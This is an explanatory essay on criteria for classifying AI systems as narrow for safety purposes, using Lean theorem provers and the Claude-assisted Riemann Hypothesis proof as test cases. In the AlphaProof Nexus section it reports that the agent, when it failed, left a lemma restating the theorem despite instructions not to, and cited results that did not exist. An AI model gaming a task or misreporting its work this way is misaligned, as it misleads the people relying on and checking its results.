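# Criteria for classifying an AI system as narrow for safety purposes

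## What "narrow" means, why safety assessors use it, and how Lean checks proofs

Narrow AI usually means a system that does one task or a small family of related tasks, such as matching faces or playing chess. Its opposite, general-purpose AI, can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Lawmakers, treaty drafters and safety researchers often treat narrow systems more leniently because they think a system with one job has fewer ways to cause harm. They disagree about what makes a system narrow. Some look at its training data, and others look at its goal, the actions it can take, or the limits its operator places on it, so they can classify the same system differently.

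Software that proves mathematical theorems illustrates the disagreement over which systems count as narrow. Suppose two systems prove the same theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The developers of the first system trained its model only to produce Lean proofs. The second system is a general coding agent. Its model can also draft emails, build websites and explain tax law, and the software around the model lets it create files and run programs. The two proofs may be identical, and both pass Lean's check.

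Only the specialist system is narrow by training, but both systems are narrow by task, at least for that afternoon. We can't tell whether either is narrow in what it could do to the computer it runs on without checking its permissions. Even the classification by training would be less clear if the developers of the specialist system had started with a general language model and then trained it on proofs.

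Both kinds of system were in large-scale use by November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. He found it with help from Claude, the company's general-purpose model, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In the same month the startup Axiom Math, which trains its own specialist models for mathematics, announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages centred on algebraic geometry. Its agents wrote about 16 million lines, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Axiom's staff gave the agents a loose structure, and the agents found tasks for themselves.

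### From weak AI to general-purpose AI

The term "weak AI" is older than "narrow AI". In 1980 the philosopher John Searle contrasted weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, with strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. His distinction had little to do with how many tasks a program can do, but later writers used the two terms to describe capability. By the 2000s, researchers who hoped to build "artificial general intelligence" were using "narrow AI" for programs that did one thing well, and many people came to treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms. In that sense, "narrow" covered practically every system that existed, so it gave assessors little help in telling one from another.

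Large language models changed this by making general-purpose AI, the counterpart to narrow AI, a product that people could buy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes general-purpose AI as AI that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The European Union's AI Act uses the term as a legal category. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, treats such labels as newer additions to an older set that includes "strong AI", and observes that people often use the newer ones interchangeably.

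The phrase "a wide variety" leaves unclear how to count tasks. A model that writes Lean proofs, repairs Lean programs and explains both in English could be described as performing three tasks or one. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) partly avoid this problem by considering how a system is built as well as its range of tasks. In their account, narrow systems perform a single, well-defined task, and developers build them for that purpose from labelled examples. General-purpose systems are based on large language models, and users can direct them to almost any task by writing a prompt.

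### Models and systems

A model is a trained network. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. For a language model, developers start with an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next fragment. The training distribution is the kinds of data used in training and their proportions.

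Most developers take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of Lean proofs. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce its own attempts, score them, and adjust the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Lean suits this method because it automatically scores each proof as a pass or a fail. OpenAI used a related method for an early Lean prover in 2022, adding each newly found proof to the training data. After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier result. A model's training lineage consists of every training stage behind it, including those of its base model.

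A system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and interface through which it runs. That software includes the harness, which calls the model repeatedly, feeds it results and gives it tools. A language model by itself only turns text into text, but in a harness it can write a proof, receive Lean's error message and try again. With access to files and a command line as well, a general-purpose model becomes a general coding agent. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "AI agents" for general-purpose systems that plan, act and delegate in pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight.

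"Narrow" can describe the model or the system, and the choice matters. Relins and Birks apply it to the model. They argue that a model's learned bias and its ability to produce plausible but unfounded explanations carry over into every product built on it, including bespoke tools whose packaging makes them look purpose-built. They hold that the distinction between narrow and general-purpose "must follow the model, not the wrapper", and that a single general-purpose step in a longer processing chain makes the whole chain general-purpose for assurance purposes.

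This is persuasive for the properties they have in mind, since a new interface does not remove a bias from the weights. It is less persuasive for effects that need a connection, because a model without network access cannot send anything over a network, whatever its training. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists some features that are internal, such as whether people can interpret the system's states. It also lists features that concern how the system interacts with its surroundings, such as whether it can alter its own input and output channels, or whether an operator can halt it. An assessor who examines only the weights or only the product will miss some of these features.

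### What assessors do with the classification

*Concepts in advanced AI governance* distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. Safety assessment falls mostly under regulation, where the word "narrow" has three uses.

Classifying a system as narrow can exempt it from a rule. Relins and Birks, for example, want police forces to pause the operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have evaluation methods and findings specific to policing. Agencies would prefer narrow tools wherever they are workable. The pause would not cover these tools, so whoever classifies a tool would also decide whether the force may use it.

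The label "narrow" can also support an inference that the system lacks some dangerous capacity. A chess program that can output only legal moves cannot write a fraudulent email, so it doesn't need to be tested for that. The inference is less direct for a theorem prover. An assessor may want to conclude that a system used only to write proofs could not find exploitable flaws in other people's software. That is an empirical claim, and it may be false even if everyone agrees that the system is narrow.

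The last use is deciding how closely to supervise the system, and Relins and Birks argue this one most fully. Building a narrow tool requires defining a correct output, which lets developers calculate an error rate and break it down by ethnicity, age or sex. An assessor can also learn something about one facial recognition deployment from findings about another, because the task stays the same. An officer who receives a match score can add context the tool lacked and decide without redoing the matching. A long written analysis from a general-purpose model is harder to review, because to find an error the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out afresh, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

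The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. It argues from how people build and check the two kinds of system, and does not compare how often each causes harm. Relins and Birks accept that narrow tools also have a poor record in criminal justice. Their argument is also difficult to apply to mathematics, because much of the advantage they describe comes from a task having a settled standard of correctness, and a general-purpose model can perform such tasks too, including writing Lean proofs.

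The three uses also have different requirements, so a classification that serves one may be worthless for another. An exemption requires a criterion that officials can apply in advance. The inference requires a true belief about abilities that the system may never have displayed. Light supervision requires a known error rate on the task itself.

### Four tests for a definition

Assessors use "narrow" as a proxy for something else they care about, usually a lower chance of serious harm. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law relies on a proxy that diverges from the law's purpose. One of its examples is American export controls in the 1990s, which set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within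 a decade, and the controls still became steadily less effective.

Four questions help to show whether a definition of "narrow" is likely to go the same way.

- Can an assessor settle it from records before use? An exemption has to operate before the system does, so the evidence should already exist, in training logs, data inventories or permission settings. Public announcements are often too thin for this. Alpöge's did not identify the version of Claude that he had used, as International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.
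- Does it survive small changes to the system? Developers fine-tune models again, operators add tools, and users rewrite prompts. If a minor edit can turn a narrow system into a general one, the assessor needs some way of hearing about the edit.
- Does it predict what the system could do outside its task? This matters most to someone who wants to infer that a dangerous capacity is absent.
- Is it hard to satisfy on paper alone? A developer who gains from the label has a reason to seek it cheaply, for instance by renaming a product or rewriting its terms of use while its abilities stay as they were.

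These tests can conflict. If an assessor can decide from documents whether a system meets a definition, a developer may be able to meet it by producing the right documents. The most direct way to learn what a system can do outside its task is to try it on other tasks, and there is no record of the results until someone has done so.

### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon began using it too, according to the Hindustan Times article. A short theorem shows how Lean works. In ordinary language, the theorem is that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

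```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_odds (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b + 1
  omega
```

The statement runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`. In it, *m* and *n* are natural numbers, the assumptions are that each is odd, and the conclusion is that their sum is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` name the two assumptions so the proof can refer to them.

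Everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` signals that it consists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. Each tactic replaces the current goal with easier ones until none is left. A number *m* is odd when *m* = 2*a* + 1 for some *a*, and the first `obtain` picks out such an *a*. The second does the same for *n* and *b*. A number is even when it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, so the proof now has to supply an *r*, and `use a + b + 1` proposes one. That leaves an equation to check:

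(2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b* + 1) + (*a* + *b* + 1).

The tactic `omega`, which automates simple arithmetic with whole numbers, finishes the job.

Introductory slides from New Mexico State University compare proving theorems in Lean to playing an interactive game. The move that takes some thought here is `use`. If the proof had proposed *a* + *b* instead, `omega` would have failed and the prover could have tried again. OpenAI gives a harder example of the same pattern, where its model had to show that an expression is always a perfect square. The model proposed *n* + 1 as the square root, and a later tactic confirmed it.

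The definitions of `Odd` and `Even` come from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use proof-checking software, describes Mathlib as an open-source project built by volunteers. A new proof can rely on anything already in the library. Adding to such a library by hand is slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a large project on the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Its organisers drew up a "blueprint" of the statements and their dependencies, and software engineers with a few free weekend hours took on one goal at a time.

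Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and users can write new ones, so Lean does not rely on tactics being correct. Each successful run of tactics produces a fully spelled-out proof, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether that proof follows from the axioms. In a 2022 interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described Lean as translating whatever he types down to the axioms of mathematics and checking it there. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean is also a full programming language, so a Lean file can run code that has nothing to do with proofs.

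A company blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, lists the main gaps that remain around the kernel. Mathlib rests on three axioms, and an author can declare more, which means assuming something without proof. The keyword `sorry` marks a missing piece of a proof and lets Lean continue as if it were there. A tactic called `native_decide` hands part of the checking to the compiler, so a reader has to trust much more code. A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem exposes any that were added. Others must also be able to repeat the check, which is why the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* tells anyone who claims a proof to put it in a project that others can compile.

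Because no person could read the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, it became an unusually public test of Lean's proof checking. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four checks that volunteers carried out within about a day.

Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools compared the theorem in his library with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. For two of those other checkers, there is also a formal guarantee that no false proof can get past them if set theory is sound. The checkers worked on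 an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them. The Lean and Mathlib communities call such code hypothetical, but the precaution makes sense for any proof too long for a person to read, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Only the first of the four checks depends on human judgement about meaning, which no kernel can replace. Suppose the theorem about odd numbers mistakenly included the assumption that *m* is even. No number is both odd and even, so any conclusion would follow, and the kernel would accept a valid but useless proof that *m* + *n* equals seventeen. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, and confirm that they express what people meant. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. For example, the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is short, but Alpöge's proof of it is not.

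A passed check shows that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. This holds whether the proof came from a specialist prover, a general coding agent or a graduate student, so an assessor who worries only about false proofs has little reason to care which of them produced it. The check provides no evidence about what else the prover can do, or what it did to the computer while producing the proof. Relins and Birks cite a related finding that programs that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use. The kernel checks only the proof, though it is far stricter than a set of tests because it examines every step, while tests only sample a program's behaviour.

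### Four definitions of "narrow"

An assessor has to use other criteria to classify the prover itself, and there are four main ones. A system is narrow by training distribution if the data behind its model come from a single domain, such as formal mathematics. It is narrow by objective if its training rewards, or its instructions demand, only one kind of result, such as a proof that the kernel accepts. It is narrow by action space and affordances if its possible outputs, and the parts of the world they can reach, allow only a small range of effects. It is narrow by deployment wrapper if the prompts, permissions, filters, sandbox, interface and terms of use around its model confine it to one task.

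## The test cases: systems that prove theorems in Lean

To apply any of these definitions to a prover, an assessor needs to know which model its developers started from and what data they trained it on, what the training rewarded, what the system's outputs can act on, and how users access it. Developers who train a prover usually describe the data and rewards in a paper. If they instead put a commercial model in a harness, they can describe only the harness, because another company trained the model and may have published little about how.

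### Models trained to write proofs

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the most specialized of the well-known provers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, who describe it in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, trained a network on code and mathematical text, then on proofs from Mathlib, and finally by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. A slightly updated version has 3 billion weights, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a collection of open problems stated in Lean.

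AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Its network takes the remaining goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how promising each resulting position is. A tree search, like those in chess and Go programs, follows the better branches, and Lean returns the new goals after each tactic. Training penalizes every tactic, so short proofs score better than long ones. The network's outputs go only to Lean. Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof itself and has not released the weights. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together performed at silver-medal level.

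Goedel-Prover-V2 started as a general language model. Lin, Tang and colleagues released it in 2025 after further training Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, on Lean problems and proofs. They generated extra problems of graded difficulty so that the model could progress from easier statements to harder ones, and they used the proofs that Lean accepted as new training examples. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for proofs that Lean accepted.

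The model writes a whole proof as text. A surrounding program compiles the proof and can return Lean's error messages so the model can try again, but the model does not choose tools or run commands. Anyone can download the weights and run them inside any software.

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to choose tools as well as write Lean. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier provers consulted Lean either too often, by submitting one tactic at a time, or too rarely, by submitting only whole proofs. Their model submits one lemma, or intermediate result, at a time, and the system stores each lemma that Lean accepts for use in later steps. The model can also search Mathlib for useful theorems and run Python scripts it writes, for example to test a claim on small numbers. It can make up to 28 tool calls in a standard attempt.

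The base model was the earlier Seed-Prover 1.0, whose own base model the paper does not name. ByteDance's researchers first fine-tuned it on synthetic examples of tool use. They then applied reinforcement learning, using public problem collections and textbooks that they had translated into Lean. The reward was 1 for a complete proof that Lean verified and −1 for anything else. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, although the reward did not depend on their number.

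The full system has two more models. One started as Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance language model, and writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The other turns that proof into a Lean outline with gaps, which the main prover then fills. During training, an outline earned a reward only if it contained at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and a language model acting as judge gave it a quality score of at least 0.7. This part of the training therefore relied on judgements that Lean cannot make.

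Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of the 660 problems (88%) in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Chen and colleagues, who developed the system, report that AlphaProof, which used far more computing per problem, solved 56%. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved a third of a harder set of problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. The paper gives a model identifier, Doubao-Seedprover-1.5, and links to a public project page, but does not state the terms of access.

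The French company Mistral AI designed Leanstral, now at version 1.5, for work on large Lean projects, where changing one definition can break many proofs elsewhere. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as an open-source agent for "proof engineering" in research-level projects. Leanstral can also try to prove claims about ordinary software once another tool has translated the program into Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Leanstral fails to prove a claim, it tries to prove the opposite. The paper also cites Mistral's report that Leanstral scored 100% on miniF2F, the benchmark on which OpenAI tested its 2022 prover.

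### AlphaProof Nexus: a general model with a specialist as a tool

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, directs the proof attempt, and AlphaProof is an optional tool. The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the model may edit. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four variants of the system.

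- **Agent A**, the basic one, runs several copies of the same loop independently. Gemini edits the file with a search-and-replace tool, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes into Gemini's next turn. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, Gemini leaves a comment on the lessons learned, and the next session starts from that file.
- **Agent B** adds AlphaProof. Gemini can send it a gap, and AlphaProof returns a proof, a proof that the claim is false, or a report of failure.
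- **Agent C** has no AlphaProof, but its copies share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks these by clarity, plausibility and novelty, and the copies tend to pick up the highest-ranked ones. The ranking is necessary because Lean only passes or fails a proof, and an evolutionary search needs to know which failures came closest.
- **Agent D** combines the database with AlphaProof.

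All four can change very little. Gemini can edit only the marked parts of one file, and in B and D it can also call AlphaProof. Files compile in isolated containers as a precaution against malicious code, and a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof uses no forbidden axiom. Google DeepMind operates the system, has used it with outside mathematicians, and has published the Lean proofs.

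The team ran Agent D on open problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. Agent D tried all 353 that had a Lean statement in the Formal Conjectures collection, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, or about 2.5%. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for every large enough *N*. In the session that the paper reproduces, Gemini answered "no" and broke the argument into lemmas. AlphaProof proved the easier ones but failed to prove the main one. Gemini assessed that lemma as too large and split it into smaller claims about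 places where powers of 3 and powers of 4 nearly coincide. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

An earlier proof of the same problem had exposed an ambiguity in the word "density". The team corrected the statement, and the agent solved the problem again.

Agent D also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. When it failed, it often left a single lemma unproved that restated the theorem in other words, even when the prompt told it not to. It also relied on lemmas that it described as established results, some of which did not exist. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned against reading too much into such successes, since AI systems solve only one or two percent of the Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones, as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's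 AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

### How much the specialist contributed

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the other variants on the nine solved problems. Agent A proved all nine, a result the team describes as surprising. They had chosen Agent D for the main run because simpler loops had done poorly on competition problems when they were planning the work.

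One attempt by C or D uses ten copies at once, while one attempt by A or B uses a single copy. To compare costs, the team ran A and B 100 times on each problem and grouped the attempts into batches that simulated several copies working in parallel. A batch succeeded if any attempt in it found a proof, and its cost was everything spent up to that point, including on attempts that hadn't found one. C and D got ten attempts per problem, enough for only a single estimate of each.

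The main text reports the outcome for six problems, on which a successful proof typically cost a few hundred dollars.

| Comparison | Result on the six problems |
|---|---|
| A and B | About equal on four; B more efficient on 12(ii) and 125 |
| D against A and B | Two to five times cheaper on 138 and 125; roughly half as cost-efficient on the other four |
| AlphaProof alone, using tree search | Solved none |
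| A with smaller Gemini models | Solved none |

These costs leave out AlphaProof's own computing, which the team estimates at about $60 per problem. Adding it would not change the ranking by more than the margin of error.

The failures in the last two rows help explain the result. The basic loop solved all nine problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed with a weaker model, so most of the system's ability came from the general model. AlphaProof's failure is less informative because the team ran it in a low-compute mode and switched off a slower one, in which it trains on variants of the problem while trying to solve it. The slower mode might have done better.

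A comparison made after the fact is also limited by how the team chose the problems. D had already solved every problem in the set, so A could tie with D but never beat it, and we can't tell whether A could have solved any of the 344 problems that D missed. The choice also favors D, because some of its nine successes may have been lucky and it might fail on a second try. And A made its hundred attempts on problems already known to have a proof that such a system could find. Someone starting with all 353 would have to spend money on hundreds of problems they couldn't solve, and the team says that finding the tractable ones was a large expense.

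Another weakness of the cost figures is that they cover only successful batches. If an agent succeeds in one batch out of five and every batch costs $100, its reported cost per proof would be $100, but the expected cost of getting a proof would be $500. Readers therefore need the solve rates to interpret the costs.

*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tests another prover, h1, on the same six problems and handles this better by reporting average spending over all groups of attempts, including those that found nothing. The prover h1 solved five of the six. Every attempt at problem 125, one of the two problems on which Agent D had a clear advantage over A, ran into Lean's time limits.

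The comparison shows that a general model with feedback from Lean was enough for these nine proofs. It also suggests that extra components still help on the hardest problems. We can't tell from it how many open problems each variant would solve from scratch.

### General models in a harness

Numina-Lean-Agent is built around Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, rather than a specially trained prover. Liu and colleagues connected Claude Code to tools for inspecting Lean proofs and searching for theorems, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the model for their Putnam run. A coding agent can read and write files and run commands, so this system can act on much more than AlphaProof can. The harness is open source, but its users need access to Anthropic's model. Working with two human experts, the agent also formalised the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a general inequality in analysis.

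*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) uses a more elaborate harness. To avoid long sessions in which a model loses track of its instructions, it splits the work among three roles, each of which calls Claude Opus 4.7 with one narrow request. A planning agent keeps a list of statements to prove and their dependency order. A Lean agent writes the proof of one statement, compiles it and repairs it. A checking agent, which can't change anything, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finished file still proves the original statement.

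When a check fails, the planning agent revises the plan. For a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups, the first plan had six statements. One file compiled, but the checking agent found that it proved a weaker claim than the plan required. The checking agent also found a helper statement that was false because an assumption was missing. The final plan had 32 statements, and Lean accepted all of them.

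Li and colleagues did no fine-tuning and used the same prompts for every problem. The model proved ten of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Usage fees, which depend on how much text the model processes, averaged about $118 per proved theorem.

EasyProver, built mainly at Amazon Web Services, gives its agents more freedom. Ganguly and colleagues use Anthropic's Fable-5 without extra training. The model can edit files, run shell commands in a sandbox, test many tactics at once and create copies of itself to work on parts of a proof. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems, all six problems from the 2026 olympiad, and nearly all the tasks in two benchmarks on software correctness.

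### Signs that the two kinds are converging

The Putnam competition set twelve new problems in December 2025, and developers of both kinds of system have since reported their results. Li and colleagues collected the scores and times. Their comparison includes AxiomProver, from Axiom Math, and Aristotle, from Harmonic. Aristotle combines a fine-tuned proof-search model with informal reasoning and is publicly available through an API.

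| System | Solved | Total time for all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | – |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 2,577 minutes |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 3,889 minutes |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | 789 minutes |

Problem A5 separated the field. Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 failed on it, and it took Numina-Lean-Agent 34 hours. MerLean-Prover needed just under four.

The scores support the claim that a general model in a good harness can match a trained specialist on this kind of problem. The times are weaker evidence, because a developer can shorten them by running more machines in parallel. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, finished its eleven problems within nine hours but used up to 40 days of processor time on each. MerLean-Prover ran on a model Anthropic released in 2026, after solutions to the problems were public, so that model's training data may have included some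 of them. Twelve problems are also too few to rank three systems that solved them all.

The best scores on FormalQualBench are further from the maximum. MerLean-Prover proved ten of the 23 theorems, one of them after the usual four-hour limit, and OpenGauss, the best open-source system before it, proved eight. Aristotle is listed with six, which nobody has validated. Codex and opencode, two general coding agents, proved five each with no special preparation for Lean, and Claude Code proved four. The underlying model still mattered a good deal. When Li and colleagues ran their harness on four of the theorems with Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, it proved all four, but more slowly. With Haiku, an even smaller model, it proved only the two short ones.

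Specialized provers have also moved towards general systems. Goedel-Prover-V2 started from a general model, Seed-Prover 1.5 runs Python and plans its proofs in prose, and AlphaProof is now a tool that Gemini calls when needed. Tsoukalas and colleagues see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". Aarhus University, where one of their co-authors works, similarly says that the strongest systems are typically harnesses around leading general models.

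AxiomProver's perfect score is a reason not to dismiss specialist training yet. The general models may also be less general than they appear. "No fine-tuning" means only that the builders of a harness didn't fine-tune the model themselves. Anthropic and Google may already have trained their models on large amounts of Lean, and neither company publishes what share of its training data is Lean.

### Claude and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

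Levent Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for his proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He directed the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas that had already worked in a much simpler setting. He found the part of number theory where something similar might happen, and near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

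This account comes from one participant, who works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Lean proof cannot show who contributed what. Claude had also failed at the problem before. Anthropic describes an earlier project in which someone asked Claude to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis and it produced a different result as a by-product, which staff mathematicians then examined.

The roughly 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, prove five theorems, which cover the Riemann Hypothesis and an extension of it to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. After the volunteers' checks, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, jointly certified on 21 November that the statement and proof of the classical Riemann Hypothesis are correct. Their certificate does not cover the extension to Dirichlet *L*-functions.

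Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five theorems and reported no errors the same day. He writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel accepted the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind them. He ran the checks with Claude Code, so a Claude-based agent helped check Claude's proof. However, the verdicts came from the compiler and the kernels, and his scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the checks without Claude Code.

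Alpöge conceded that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and said he had been joking about a 250,000-page written version. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The compact version proves the same results in less than half of one percent of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also obtained favourable results.

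Mathematicians do not yet understand the argument in full. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules, which its president says date from "a pre-AI era", require publication and then at least two years of scrutiny.

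Far less is public about the system that produced the proof. Alpöge reportedly used an internal version of Claude, but that report does not describe the model's training, and the press accounts do not describe the harness around it or the permissions it had while it wrote the proof.

### The four facts for each system

In the table, "not disclosed" means the developer left the fact out of its published account, and "unconfirmed" means the fact may be public but lacks a reliable source.

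| System | Base model and training data | What training rewarded | What it can act on | How users get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Own network; code and mathematical text, Mathlib proofs, millions of translated problems | Proofs that Lean accepts, with a cost for each tactic | Lean, one tactic at a time | Google DeepMind runs it; weights not public |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, a general model; Lean problems and proofs, many of them synthetic | Proofs that Lean accepts | Text only; a program around it runs Lean | Free download of the weights |
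| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Seed-Prover 1.0, whose own base is not disclosed; public problem sets and textbooks in Lean | Main prover: 1 for a verified proof, −1 otherwise. Outline model: Lean's check plus a language model's score | Lean, Mathlib search, Python | Model identifier and project page; terms of access not disclosed |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Lean projects; full list of tools unconfirmed | Open source |
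| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model; proportions of training data not disclosed. B and D add AlphaProof | Gemini: not disclosed in detail. AlphaProof: as above | Marked parts of one Lean file; AlphaProof in B and D | Google DeepMind runs it, with outside mathematicians as collaborators; proofs public |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 for Putnam 2025; proportions of training data not disclosed | Claude: not disclosed in detail. No further training | Files, commands, Lean tools, theorem search | Open-source harness; users need access to Claude |
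| MerLean-Prover | Claude Opus 4.7; proportions of training data not disclosed | Claude: not disclosed in detail. No further training | Proof plan, Lean files, compiler | Research harness that uses paid access to Claude; public release unconfirmed |
| EasyProver | Fable-5; proportions of training data not disclosed | Fable-5: not disclosed in detail. No further training | Files, sandboxed shell, Lean tools, copies of itself | Research system; public release unconfirmed |
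| Claude in the Riemann proof | Internal version of Claude; version and training data not disclosed | Not disclosed | Wrote Lean files; harness, tools and permissions unconfirmed | Internal to Anthropic; the proof is public |

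## Narrow by training distribution

Under this definition, a system is narrow if its training data comes from a narrow domain. A program trained only on chess positions can't know anything about banking, and a model trained only on proofs should know little besides mathematics. Laws that depend on whether a developer trained a model on broad data rely on the same reasoning. The definition is hard to apply because developers train most provers in several stages, and whether a prover is narrow depends on which stages count.

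### Three versions of the criterion

Suppose the domain is formal mathematics, meaning statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, and reasoning about them. The criterion then has three versions.

- The last-stage version looks only at the final stage of training. A model is narrow if all the data in that stage come from the domain, whatever came before.
- The whole-lineage version looks at every stage, including those of the base model. A model is narrow if the data in all of them come from the domain.
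- The generated-data version adds a condition about where the data came from. A program must have generated them from the rules of the domain, without human-written text and without the output of any model that learned from such text.

A model that meets the generated-data version also meets the whole-lineage version, and any model that meets the whole-lineage version also meets the last-stage version. All three need some tolerance, since a few stray documents shouldn't make a theorem prover count as a general model. An assessor would have to choose how many to allow.

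Goedel-Prover-V2, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3, is narrow under the last-stage version of the criterion and general under the whole-lineage version. The table covers the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model, which has 32 billion weights. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The Qwen3 figures come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Stage | Amount | Content |
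|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general | Over 30 trillion tokens | Text in 119 languages and dialects |
| Qwen3, reasoning | About 5 trillion tokens | A larger share of science, code and reasoning |
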